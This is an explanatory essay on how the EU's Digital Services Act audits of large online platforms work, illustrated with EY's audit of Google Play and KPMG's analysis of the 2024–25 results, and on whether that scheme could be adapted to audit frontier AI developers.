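# The EU's platform audits under the Digital Services Act as a model for auditing frontier AI developers

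## What the platform audits are and why AI policy looks to them

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online intermediaries, the companies that host, rank or pass on what other people publish, sell or search for. It entered into force in November 2022. Its duties grow with a service's size, and the heaviest fall on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates and supervises these services. Each must pay an independent auditor every year to judge whether it has complied with the law, and publish the result. Auditors have produced three rounds of reports since 2024, which show how private firms carry out such audits. Companies that build the most capable AI models face calls for similar outside checks, so these reports are also relevant to AI policy.

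### Designated services and their duties

The European Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023, among them Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Google Search, Amazon's store and Wikipedia. Its list has since grown to 25 platforms and three search engines. All are large, but they vary widely in audience and purpose. YouTube reports 416.6 million monthly users in the EU and the gaming platform Roblox 46.6 million, and the same rules bind a hotel-booking site, Google Maps and three pornography sites. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult webcam site, in May 2025 after its user numbers fell below the threshold. On 31 August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine. The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline for these three to comply.

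Many of the duties are specific. A platform must give users a way to report illegal content and handle their reports in a timely and diligent manner. It must label advertisements and show who paid for them, and a designated service must also keep a public, searchable archive of the ads it has run. A platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and order what a user sees. Designated services must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. An outsider with access can check most of this fairly directly, though a word like "timely" is open to interpretation.

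Articles 34 and 35 are much more open. Article 34 requires a designated service to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that stem from its design, its functioning and its use. In the DSA the term means harm to society, and Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, a legal study of the new audit mandates, set out its four categories:

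- the spread of illegal content;
- effects on fundamental rights;
- effects on democratic processes;
- a broad remainder that includes public health and gender-based violence.

(The EU's AI Act uses the same term to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models.) The company has to examine its data practices, content moderation and interface design, as well as the chance of coordinated manipulation of its service. The Digital Services Act doesn't prescribe a method or set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

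Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. Suppose a video app's recommender keeps showing dieting clips to a 14-year-old. The company must judge how likely and severe the harm is, and then decide whether a warning label is enough or the algorithm has to change, with no agreed measure for either decision.

### The annual audit

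Article 37, which Prighter's *Independent audit* reproduces in full, requires every designated service to undergo an audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers all the duties described above and any commitments the company has made under EU codes of conduct and crisis protocols. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must have no conflict of interest. It may not do related consulting for the company in the twelve months before or after the audit, serve for more than ten consecutive years, or charge a fee that depends on the result. It delivers a written report with an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and adds recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report that sets out its response and its reasons for declining any recommendation.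 Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436 (the audit regulation) later added rules on procedure and method.

### What separates an audit from other checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of AI companies, defines an audit in general as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. A qualified party carries it out to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. This definition presupposes a standard to audit against, which is hard to supply under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act.

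An auditor checks a platform against every applicable duty each year, without needing to suspect a breach, and cannot punish anyone. A regulator's investigation, by contrast, starts from a suspicion and can end in a penalty. For example, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The auditor's opinion does not bind the Commission. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, the EU's official summary of the audit regulation, the Commission can take the audit results into account in its supervision.

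Outside researchers also test platforms, often without the company's consent. They may, for example, create fake user accounts and record what the platform shows them. Academics have long called such studies "audits". The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, calls them "adversarial" to distinguish them from "cooperative" audits, which a company commissions and pays for. The DSA audit is cooperative. Adversarial researchers choose their own questions but see the service mostly from outside, while a commissioned auditor can read internal documents and interview staff, on terms it has agreed with the company.

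A model evaluation is narrower than any of these. It tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. An auditor may run evaluations or rerun the company's own, but the results alone do not show who read them or whether the company acted on them before release.

### How sure the auditor has to be

The audit regulation requires reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor must gather enough evidence to state directly whether the company complied. Under limited assurance, the weaker grade, the auditor does less work and states only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material problem.

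Terzis and colleagues explain that financial auditors do not give absolute assurance because they work from samples and from estimates that later events can prove wrong, they may face sophisticated fraud, and the audit has to remain affordable. They also complain that "reasonable assurance" is not firmly defined and leaves a great deal to professional discretion. Booking.com told the Commission that other sectors generally keep the standard for highly quantitative subjects, and Google predicted that auditors would apply it inconsistently, but the Commission retained it. Booking.com's objection is weak for the specific duties, since a sample of notices can show how quickly a platform handled them. It is stronger for Article 34, because no sample can establish whether a company has correctly rated the danger to an election.

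The level of assurance also limits what an auditor can catch. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI companies and equate reasonable assurance with the second. They write that an auditor at that level can detect negligence, cherry-picked test results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas it examines, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. The two higher levels are meant to address concealment, but in January 2026 they judged neither to be technically or organisationally feasible yet. A legislature that applied the DSA's standard to AI developers should therefore expect auditors to find carelessness more reliably than a hidden training run.

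### A governance audit of a frontier developer

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders examining these companies have mostly tested their models. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found comparatively little attention to how the companies manage risk. They knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. In one of the nearest precedents, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues place this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels.

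A governance audit examines how a developer identifies, decides on and controls risk. If a company's policy forbids releasing a model until it has passed tests for help with biological weapons, an evaluator would run such tests. A governance auditor would ask for the release checklist, the record of the decision and the log of staff objections, and would interview people in safety, security, policy and product to learn how the company makes such decisions in practice. The auditor would also repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether they ran as described, and confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use. It would ask for records of how the company allocates its computing hardware, since gaps in them may indicate undisclosed activity.

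Brundage and colleagues argue for this breadth because of what they call abstraction error, in which an auditor mistakes a correct finding about one part for a finding about the whole company. They describe several ways this can happen. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a research model with wider permissions runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may become unsafe once an engineer chains them into an agent that acts over many steps. The public interface may be well defended while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, sit on a server that a thief can reach. Their proposal therefore combines governance review, model tests and hardware records in a single audit.

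### Where the comparison comes from, and who doubts it

Platforms and AI developers both have to assess new, loosely defined harms that their own products help to cause. Neither has rules like those that financial auditors have refined since the nineteenth century, and both have a commercial interest in finding little harm. One obvious remedy is to have an outsider check the assessment, which the DSA already requires for platforms.

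Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from food and consumer product testing, aviation and other safety-critical engineering, penetration testing (in which hired hackers probe a company's defences) and financial auditing. Much of what they recommend nevertheless resembles Article 37, including access to non-public information, fees that do not depend on the result, and a report with conclusions and recommendations. They also prefer private auditors under public oversight to government inspectors, because they think most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. The resemblance does not amount to an endorsement of the DSA, since they also want assessments that expire when the system changes and research into ways to pay auditors without the money coming from the audited company.

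The doubts about the platform audit concern this reliance on private judgement. Terzis and colleagues expect the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to shape the practice around routines they can standardise and sell, rather than the more inventive methods that researchers have developed. They also think the firms and start-ups competing for DSA work are likely to seek work under the AI Act. If they are right, AI auditing could inherit the habits of platform auditing even where legislators do not copy the law. Verfassungsblog's *Auditing Platforms under the Digital Services Act* objects on constitutional grounds that, where the duties are vague and the guidance is thin, an auditor chosen by the audited company decides what the law means. It proposes more detailed rules from the Commission and a larger role for other stakeholders. The Mozilla Foundation welcomed the mandate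 but feared that audits would become a rubber stamp, with auditors examining only areas where the platforms had already disclosed some information.

All three wrote before the first round of reports came out. Their warnings are predictions based on the text of the law and the history of the audit industry, and can be checked against the reports.

### The argument in four premises

To recommend the platform audit as a template for frontier developers, one has to accept four claims:

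1. The audits reveal non-compliance.
2. They do so because of their design.
3. The design suits AI developers.
4. Law can carry it over.

Copying the whole scheme requires all of them, but a narrower version of each of the four is enough to borrow only a part, such as the rule that a company must answer every recommendation in public.

To judge whether the audits reveal important non-compliance, readers need to know which duties the negative opinions concern and whether the auditors found anything the Commission and the public did not already know. A count of negative opinions is not enough, because an auditor might find dozens of breaches of the rules on advertising archives and report nothing about elections or children. Article 37 also allows auditors to leave out elements they were unable to audit, provided they explain why, and Terzis and colleagues worry that auditors will use this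 provision to avoid the hardest social questions.

Even if the audit reports reveal breaches, the audit's design may deserve little of the credit, because the DSA also provides for Commission investigations, data access for approved researchers, and risk assessments by the platforms themselves. A company already under investigation has good reason to be frank with its auditor, and the auditor can learn about suspected breaches from the Commission's public announcements. If the audit works only alongside these other checks, a legislature that copied Article 37 without a strong regulator behind it would get much less from it.

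How well the design suits AI developers probably depends on which part of the company is audited. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so a yearly report is a poor match. But they suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year for matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Another difficulty is that DSA audits apply to services with many users, whereas a developer may run its riskiest model only inside the company.

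That difficulty is also legal, because the DSA's audit duty depends on the number of monthly users, which is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A developer could train a highly capable system that has no users. A legislature would need a different trigger, based on capability, computing power or spending, and would have to write duties specific enough for an auditor to test. Brundage and colleagues treat meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them as conditions for auditing to work. ChatGPT's designation does not remove the problem, since the resulting audit covers only one service under the DSA's duties and leaves out OpenAI's other models.

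## How an audit runs, from contract to published report

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the audit regulation, sets out the stages of a platform audit in 18 articles and adds templates for the auditor's report and the company's reply. EY's audit of Google Play, Google's app store, covering June 2024 to May 2025, shows how an accounting firm applies these rules. Google (2025) published EY's report with the contract and risk ratings it was based on.

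### The contract and the handover

The company and the auditor first sign a written agreement. Article 7 of the audit regulation requires the agreement to list every duty under audit, divide the work among the firms involved, name contact points for data requests, set the timetable and provide a way to settle disputes. The auditor attaches the agreement to its report and discloses any later changes.

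Engagement letters for financial audits normally stay private, so the annex is unusually informative, although Google blacked out the fees. The contract between Google and EY, signed on 10 January 2025, covers five Google services. Google must pass on whistle-blower allegations relevant to the audit and tell EY about technical incidents. It must also disclose any use of generative AI in preparing the information it gives EY. Another clause lets the parties agree to leave out duties that fall outside EY's experience.

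The list of duties can change from year to year. EY did not examine codes of conduct in this audit because no code yet bound Google Play under the DSA. According to KPMG, the codes on hate speech and disinformation have since widened what auditors examine.

Article 5 then requires the company to give the auditor information before the auditor carries out any procedure. The core is a description of the company's internal controls for each duty, which are the measures it uses to monitor and ensure its own compliance, such as a second reviewer or an automatic alert. The company must also provide all present and past measurements from these controls, and the benchmarks it uses to judge its compliance. It must explain who takes decisions and how its algorithms interact, and share any analysis it has made of its own risks of non-compliance. Article 5 also extends the DSA's duty of access to staff,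 computer systems and test environments, including those of contractors.

An early handover saves the auditor months of searching in an unfamiliar company. It also means the auditor starts from the company's own account of what its duties require, because Article 10 requires the auditor to base its criteria on the company's benchmarks.

### Estimating the chance of a wrong verdict

Before choosing its methods, the auditor estimates for each duty the audit risk, which is the risk that it reaches an incorrect conclusion. Article 9 requires it to consider three components, which Article 2 defines:

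- Inherent risk is the risk of non-compliance that comes from the service's nature, design, use and context, and from the nature of the duty. A video app popular with children carries more of it under the rules on minors than a hotel-booking site does.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's internal controls fail to prevent a misstatement, or to detect and correct it in time. A misstatement is wrong or missing information given to the auditor, whether or not the company intended it.
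- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor overlooks a misstatement that matters for its verdict.

The regulation gives no formula for combining the three. Accountants commonly multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the product of three probabilities: that something is wrong, that the company's controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too. An auditor's work can change only the third, called detection risk, so the auditor decides how much audit risk to accept and solves for detection risk.

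Suppose an auditor is checking whether a platform tells people how to challenge its decisions, and will accept a 5% chance of wrongly passing the platform. The auditor puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%, so it can accept a detection risk of up to 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. If it later discovers that the employees who should review the platform's messages to users about this never did, the control risk rises to 100% and the maximum detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 1), or 10%.

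That change requires a larger sample. If one message in 20 lacks the required information, the probability that a random sample of *n* messages contains no faulty one is 0.95 to the power *n*. The auditor needs 28 messages to bring this probability below 25% and 45 to bring it below 10%.

The formula fits the DSA imperfectly. It covers only verdicts that are too favourable, whereas the regulation counts any incorrect conclusion. The regulation also defines inherent risk in terms of non-compliance, but the other two risks in terms of false information. A company can break a rule without giving false information, by reporting the breach honestly. The percentages are an auditor's estimates, so the result helps to plan the audit but does not measure how often auditors are wrong.

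EY used words instead of percentages. The ratings in Google's published report fall into four combinations:

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk | Example of a duty (DSA article) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Assessing systemic risks (34(1)) |
| Low | High | Moderate | Telling people what happened to their report of illegal content (16(5)) |
| High | Low | High | Giving users the required details when restricting their content (17(3)) |
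| Low | Low | High | Bearing the costs of certain out-of-court disputes (21(5)) |

A low detection risk means EY had to examine a duty most closely. EY rated control risk high for 71 of the 75 duties it audited, including many for which it had decided not to rely on Google's controls, so a high rating does not mean EY found the controls poor.

Article 9 also requires the auditor to update its analysis when new evidence materially affects it. EY revised its ratings for four duties, including the duty to confirm receipt of a notice about illegal content. EY had planned to rely on Google's controls for that duty, but after learning more about the process, it raised the control risk from low to high and added direct checks.

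### Fixing the method in advance

Under Article 10, the auditor must design its method before carrying out any procedure. It sets the criteria for each duty and lists the tests, analyses and evidence it intends to use. It also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would reasonably affect the verdict. The final report must describe this plan and any later departure from it.

The rule makes it harder for an auditor to relax a threshold after seeing an awkward result. Registering a medical trial before recruiting patients serves a similar purpose, but trial registers are public from the start, while a DSA audit plan is published only with the finished report. To check that the plan came first, a regulator would have to ask for the auditor's working papers. EY's contract allows the firm to hand them over.

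EY would find against Google if a control was not suitably designed and working for at least 95% of the period, or if the actual or projected error exceeded 5%. It also left room for other serious faults that a percentage would not capture. The same 5% limit applied to the contact page for public authorities and to the duty to alert the police about threats to life. When EY checked the automatic transfer of reports of child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house that collects them, it treated an error rate below 5% as immaterial. The regulation allows a separate threshold for each duty, so EY could have set a stricter one there.

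### When an auditor has to test an algorithm

Article 10(5) distinguishes between three kinds of work, which the DSA's duty to explain a recommender system can illustrate:

- To check an internal control, the auditor finds out whether the company has a routine for updating its explanation when engineers change the ranking, and whether the routine works.
- In a substantive analytical procedure, the auditor examines information to infer whether the company complied. It might compare the published explanation with engineering documents and system logs.
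- A test is a measurement or experiment. The auditor might create simulated users, change one factor at a time and record whether the ranking responds as the explanation claims.

The auditor must check the controls and carry out substantive analytical procedures for every duty. Direct tests of compliance, including tests of algorithms, are mandatory mainly where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". When choosing its methods, the auditor also decides whether other tests are necessary, and must run any that are.

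The regulation lists some grounds for doubt, including the auditor's own scepticism about what the company has presented, reports from the European Board for Digital Services (which brings together the national regulators), Commission guidance, and events such as a crisis during the audit. The list is open-ended, so an auditor could also act on an academic study or a newspaper investigation, but Article 10 does not require it to treat either as a reason for testing.

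The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, go further. Recital 30 says that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests" and mentions data scraping, adversarial testing and independent reproduction of the company's accuracy figures. Recital 25 also covers chat functions built on large language models. It advises the auditor to assess the company's controls first and then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. The tests should include some of the system itself. But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its articles. An auditor who has no doubts can therefore judge a recommender system from documents, logs and interviews, provided it can defend that choice as sufficient for reasonable assurance.

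EY also checked Google's controls less thoroughly than Article 10(5) appears to require. For 24 of the 75 duties, it did not assess the controls' design and operation because it considered direct checks of compliance more efficient. This matters little for a duty such as publishing a contact address, since anyone can look at the page. But the 24 also include two of the rules on explaining recommender systems, where controls matter more because they have to keep the explanation accurate when engineers change the system between the auditor's checks.

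### The accountants' standard and the evidence

The audit regulation does not prescribe a professional standard. The auditor only has to state which standards it applied, using the report template that the European Commission annexed to the regulation. EY used ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, together with American attestation standards. An accountant working under ISAE 3000 measures a subject against criteria and gives a conclusion meant to increase other people's confidence in the result. Google's managers signed a statement that Google Play had complied except in certain respects, and EY examined that statement. For reasonable assurance, the accountant must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level", which the standard's definition does not express as a percentage.

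Accountants gather evidence under the standard with a handful of general techniques:

- Inspection means examining records, such as the emails that Google sent to people who had reported content.
- Observation means watching staff carry out a process.
- Inquiry means asking people questions. EY typically began with a walkthrough of the process with Google's managers and ended by asking them whether anything had changed since.
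- Confirmation means getting an answer directly from an outside party, for instance by asking someone who reported an app whether Google ever replied.
- Re-performance means repeating a procedure independently. EY followed the route to Google Play's help channels itself from an internet address in the EU.

EY's description of its methods does not mention confirmation, and EY recorded no consultation with third parties. Its evidence therefore came largely from Google's records, Google's staff and public pages. Such evidence is adequate for auditing many duties, but it gives the auditor few chances to learn of problems that Google's systems did not record.

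Article 11 requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, whether it comes from the company or from elsewhere. Article 12 lets the auditor choose the size of any sample and the sampling method without interference from the company. The sample must represent the whole audited period and take account of personalisation, changes to the service and, where appropriate, groups such as minors. The auditor must justify its choices in the report.

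EY said it typically sampled 5 to 25 items, depending on the number of cases, when it could draw on several controls or other supporting evidence. When it relied on direct checks alone, or on a single control, it enlarged the sample, for example to 60, or did additional work. If it found one apparently random fault in a sample of 25, it would examine at least 15 more items, but it treated a systematic fault as non-compliance immediately. If the true failure rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no failures about 5% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 28% of the time. The smaller sample is defensible only because EY combined it with other evidence.

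Sampling suits notices and emails, which are much alike, but it is harder for a recommender system that shows each user something different. Recital 33 suggests sampling from the separate groups that personalisation creates, or stating and justifying the margin of error. Choosing those groups is a difficult research task for a service with 400 million users.

### Auditing a risk assessment

Articles 13 and 14 add special methods for auditing the DSA's most open-ended duties, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, by turning them into questions for the auditor to investigate. Suppose a video app has concluded that its recommender poses little danger to teenagers' mental health. Under Article 13, the auditor examines how the company identified the risk and judged its probability and severity, whether it considered differences between countries and languages, and what scientific evidence it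 used. The auditor also checks whether the company tested its assumptions with the people most affected, in this case teenagers, whether it assessed new features before launch if they were likely to have a critical impact on risk, and whether it has the means to keep supporting documents for at least three years.

The auditor also has to evaluate how the compliance officers did their jobs and how the company's management body took part in decisions about risk. It works from the full risk assessment, including parts kept confidential from the public.

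Under Article 14, the auditor examines what the company did about the risks. The European Commission requires the auditor to compare how the company addressed each risk before and after introducing a measure, and to assess whether the measures together respond to all the risks. The auditor also reviews the measures the company decided not to use. The before-and-after comparison is probably the hardest part. If the video app introduced reminders to take a break, it would need figures on night-time use by minors from before the change. Someone would also have to rule out other explanations for any drop, such as the end of the school holidays.

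Some of these questions have factual answers. For example, an auditor can check whether the company consulted teenagers by asking for the dates and notes. Other questions are about whether an assessment was "appropriate", and the regulation has no scale for judging that. Here too, the auditor tests algorithms only if it has doubts or chooses testing as a method, even though the recommender system may be the main source of the risk.

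### One duty from benchmark to recommendation

Article 16(5) of the DSA requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content, without undue delay, what it has decided and how they can challenge the decision. Google's benchmark for "undue delay" was five business days after it had processed the notice, with exceptions for circumstances such as abnormal volumes or technical faults.

EY rated the inherent risk low and the control risk high, and planned both control checks and direct checks. Its staff walked through the process with Google's managers, assessed the design and drew a sample of 30 notices. Google's internal records showed that it had sent the decisions on time. But in two cases Google had enough information to decide on the notice and did not tell the person how to challenge the outcome. EY also inspected the controls over changes to the relevant software and access to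 it, and asked managers whether the process had changed since the walkthrough.

Two failures in 30 is 6.7%, above the 5% threshold, and EY gave a negative conclusion on this duty. It recommended a review to ensure that Google includes the missing information when it sends an unfavourable decision, and set a deadline of 28 February 2026 for the change.

The finding is specific enough for the company to act on and for the next auditor to check, but it is weaker evidence of how common the fault was. If the 30 notices were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22% (a 95% confidence interval). EY does not explain in its entry why it chose 30 notices. Nor does it explain whether the two failures came from a faulty template or careless staff, and its recommendation leaves Google to find the cause.

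### Deadlines, publication and redaction

For a newly designated service, the first audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish its report within a year of that start. Each later period begins where the previous one ended. Articles 37 and 42 of the DSA, which Prighter reproduces, set the deadlines after the report arrives. EY recorded when Google met them in the first round:

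| Step | Deadline | Google Play, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Company receives the audit report | Start of the calendar below | 27 September 2024 |
| Company sends the audit report to the regulators | Without undue delay | 29 September 2024 |
| Company adopts its audit implementation report | One month after receiving the recommendations | 27 October 2024 |
| Company publishes the reports | Three months after receiving the audit report | 28 November 2024 |

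The regulators are the European Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the company has its EU base. In its published answers on the reporting rules, the Commission says the first audit reports were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024. Google's arrived more than three weeks after 4 September. EY still found that Google had sent and published its reports on time, because the deadlines for sending and publishing run from the day the company receives the audit report.

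Audit findings can reach the public long after the events they describe, even when the audit is on time. The 2024–25 audit period for Google Play began on 1 June 2024, EY signed its report on 27 August 2025, and Google then had until late November to publish it. The public might therefore wait almost 18 months to learn of a failure from the first days of the period. Google publishes its implementation report at the same time, but EY gave no assurance on its contents. The next year's audit must examine whether the company met its obligations under Article 37, including the duty to reply to the recommendations.

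The company must also publish its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and, where applicable, information about the people it consulted. The European Commission says the public should be able to compare the company's assessment with the auditor's findings. But it also tells companies to publish their latest assessment even if it falls outside the audited period. Readers may then have a new assessment and an audit of the old one, and have to wait a year for the audit of the new one.

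Under Article 42(5), as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 42 Transparency reporting obligations*, a company may remove information from the public version if publishing it might disclose confidential information, create significant security vulnerabilities for the service, undermine public security or harm users. The regulators still receive the complete report, with a statement of reasons for the removals.

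The Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. It expects companies to black out text so that readers can see where something is missing, and to justify each redaction separately. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as an infringement of the DSA. EY compared the public versions of Google's first-round reports with the complete versions and accepted the reasons for every removal.

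EY wrote that its report was solely for Google, the Commission and the Irish regulator, and that nobody else should use it. Researchers and journalists can read the published report, but EY disclaims responsibility to them for any errors in it.

### Steps that an AI rule could copy unchanged

Much of this procedure does not depend on the company being a platform. A legislature could copy almost word for word the rules on the written agreement and its publication, the handover before work starts, and access to staff, systems and contractors. For a frontier developer, the handover would include the controls that should prevent a release before safety tests are complete, and the record of who may override them. The regulation's definition of a misstatement would be especially useful because it includes errors in a test environment that the company provides. That definition would cover an AI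 developer that gave its auditor a safer version of a model than the one in use.

Audits of AI developers could also keep the risk analysis for each duty, the plan fixed in advance, the rules on evidence and the duty to justify samples. Developers could still be required to reply to the auditor's recommendations within one month and to send the regulator the complete report, with reasons for each redaction in the public version. They would probably redact much more on security grounds than platforms do, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could itself be dangerous. The public version might then contain little about the most serious risks, and the regulator would need staff able to assess the complete report.

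For AI, the rule on testing should change to require tests of the model by default, instead of only when the auditor has doubts. Documents and interviews can show whether a developer followed its release procedure, but not what its model can do. The questions in Articles 13 and 14 about sources, consultation and management would stay, but the articles would need a new list of risks.

Error thresholds and samples also need more thought than the regulation requires. A 5% error rate may be tolerable when the error is missing information about appeals, but a developer that skipped safety tests for 5% of its releases could do great harm. Some dangerous failures are also far rarer than the faults EY looked for. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 random trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Software can run that many, but the result is informative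 only if the trials resemble the ways people will use or attack the model.

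## What the opinions mean and how platforms have scored

EY reached a negative conclusion on Google Play's messages to people who report illegal content, and under the audit regulation that was enough to make the opinion on the whole service negative. Most designated services have received a negative opinion, some for a couple of partial breaches and others for more than a dozen outright failures. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore much more informative than the overall opinion.

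### Three grades and a rule for combining them

Article 8 of the European Commission's audit regulation gives the auditor three grades for each duty:

- "Positive" means that the auditor has concluded, with reasonable assurance, that the company complied.
- "Positive with comments" also means that the company complied, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmark or recommends improvements that would not change the verdict.
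- "Negative" means that the auditor has concluded, with the same level of assurance, that the company did not comply.

A "positive with comments" opinion can contain quite serious criticism, which a count of negative opinions would miss. For example, a marketplace might set itself 30 days to answer complaints and always meet that target. According to recital 16, an auditor who accepts the target but considers it slow should choose "positive with comments" and explain the concern.

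The auditor then derives the overall opinion from the individual conclusions by a fixed rule. The opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative, "positive with comments" if none is negative but at least one is "positive with comments", and "positive" only if every conclusion is "positive". The rule gives every conclusion the same weight, so an outdated contact address counts as much as a failure to assess risks to children. Codes of conduct are the one exception, because the auditor gives a separate opinion on each code a company has signed.

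A company can also receive a negative conclusion for a breach it has already fixed. If it broke a rule for only part of the year, the auditor must document this. Under recital 17, the conclusion is still negative, but the auditor should record that the company complied for the rest of the year.

### How "except for" becomes a negative

Financial auditors use a different scale. An unqualified opinion means that the accounts are sound in all material respects. A qualified opinion means that they are sound "except for" certain stated matters, and an adverse opinion means that they are wrong as a whole. The audit regulation has no qualified grade, so EY had to translate. The colour legend in Google's published report shows how it did so:

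| EY's term | What EY found | Grade under the audit regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Google complied | Positive, or positive with comments |
| "Except for", remediated | Google partly failed to comply but has since fixed the problem | Negative |
| "Except for" | Google partly failed to comply | Negative |
| Adverse | Google did not comply | Negative |

EY headed its overall verdict on Google Play "Qualified (Negative) Opinion". It wrote that, except for the matters it described, Google Play had complied "in all material respects". The audit regulation makes this a fail, although an accountant would read it as a pass with reservations. EY's wording closely matches the statement that Google's managers had signed, so the company and its auditor broadly agreed despite the negative result.

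Accountants have a fourth outcome, the disclaimer of opinion, for when they lack the evidence to reach a verdict. The audit regulation has no such grade, but Article 8(8) requires an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion or an overall opinion with reasonable assurance to explain why in the report.

The aggregation rule handles these gaps poorly. If an auditor gives 69 positive conclusions and cannot judge the 70th duty, none of the three overall grades applies. But if one of the 69 is "positive with comments", the service meets the literal test for that grade overall, even though nobody has established whether it complied with the 70th duty.

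### Results in 2024 and 2025

The first round covered 19 services. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, so the aggregation rule should have produced 18 negative opinions. But KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share of negative opinions at 84%, or 16 services. The remaining two of those 18 probably received no overall opinion, as happened with Facebook and Instagram a year later.

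KPMG analysed 23 reports from the second round. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025. Nineteen services received a negative opinion, Snapchat a "positive with comments" and Stripchat a "positive". KPMG classed Facebook and Instagram as having no overall opinion, because of the number of Commission investigations still under way.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
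| Services counted | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 (84%) | 19 (83%) |
| Duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Some of the overall results are less certain than they appear in the table. The auditors of Snapchat, Stripchat and Pornhub did not state an overall opinion, so KPMG inferred one from their individual conclusions. Both favourable results in 2025 are among these inferences. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any duty but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the volume of investigations. Article 8 does not provide for a negative opinion on that basis, and investigations led to a different outcome at Facebook and Instagram.

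It is also unclear whether the auditor of Facebook and Instagram was right to give no opinion. If it had established even one breach, Article 8 required a negative opinion. KPMG names Stripchat and Snapchat as the only platforms without negative conclusions, which implies that Facebook and Instagram had some. But KPMG's statements conflict, because it also reports that X had none.

KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audited Amazon's store, AliExpress and TikTok in the first round, but a separate count supports its figures for that year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a legal study of the first 19 reports, sorts the conclusions into "in compliance", "partly compliant" and "not compliant". Its table adds up to 1,195 duties with a verdict across all services. Of these, 1,063 (89%) were in compliance and 132 (11%) were partly or not compliant, which matches KPMG's split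 between the two positive grades and the negative one. In another 110 cases the auditor reached no verdict, and KPMG's three percentages exclude such cases.

Negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, but four of the 23 services were new in 2025, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The fall also does not by itself prove that compliance improved. Individual results can change abruptly, as when Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to 23%, the highest share of any service. Part of that figure may come from KPMG's method, because Wikipedia's auditor gave verdicts on whole articles of the DSA and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty within the article.

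### Which duties the platforms fail

In KPMG's breakdown for 2025, most of the failures concern procedure. The worst result was for Article 16(5), which Google Play had also failed. On that article, 43% of the platforms received a negative conclusion, up from 15% the year before. About a quarter failed the duty to suspend people who repeatedly submit unfounded notices or complaints. No service received a negative conclusion on explaining its recommender system or on giving researchers access to data.

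Auditors also rarely reached negative conclusions on the most open-ended duties. On the duty to identify and assess systemic risks, 5% of services received a negative conclusion, 45% a "positive with comments" and 32% a "positive". Auditors reached no conclusion for the remaining 18%. On the duty to protect minors, 10% of services received a negative conclusion and 14% received no conclusion.

These figures partly show whether the audits reveal important non-compliance. Auditors find many breaches where they can count messages and deadlines. The low failure rate for risk assessment could mean that companies do this work adequately, or that auditors hesitate to fail a company on a duty that has no agreed measure of compliance. The large share of comments fits the second explanation better, and KPMG attributes that share to the broad and subjective interpretation of Articles 34 and 35.

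The audits first covered the code of conduct on hate speech in 2025. YouTube received a negative opinion on it and LinkedIn received a "positive with comments", while the auditors of Facebook, Instagram and X gave no opinion.

### What is known about 2026

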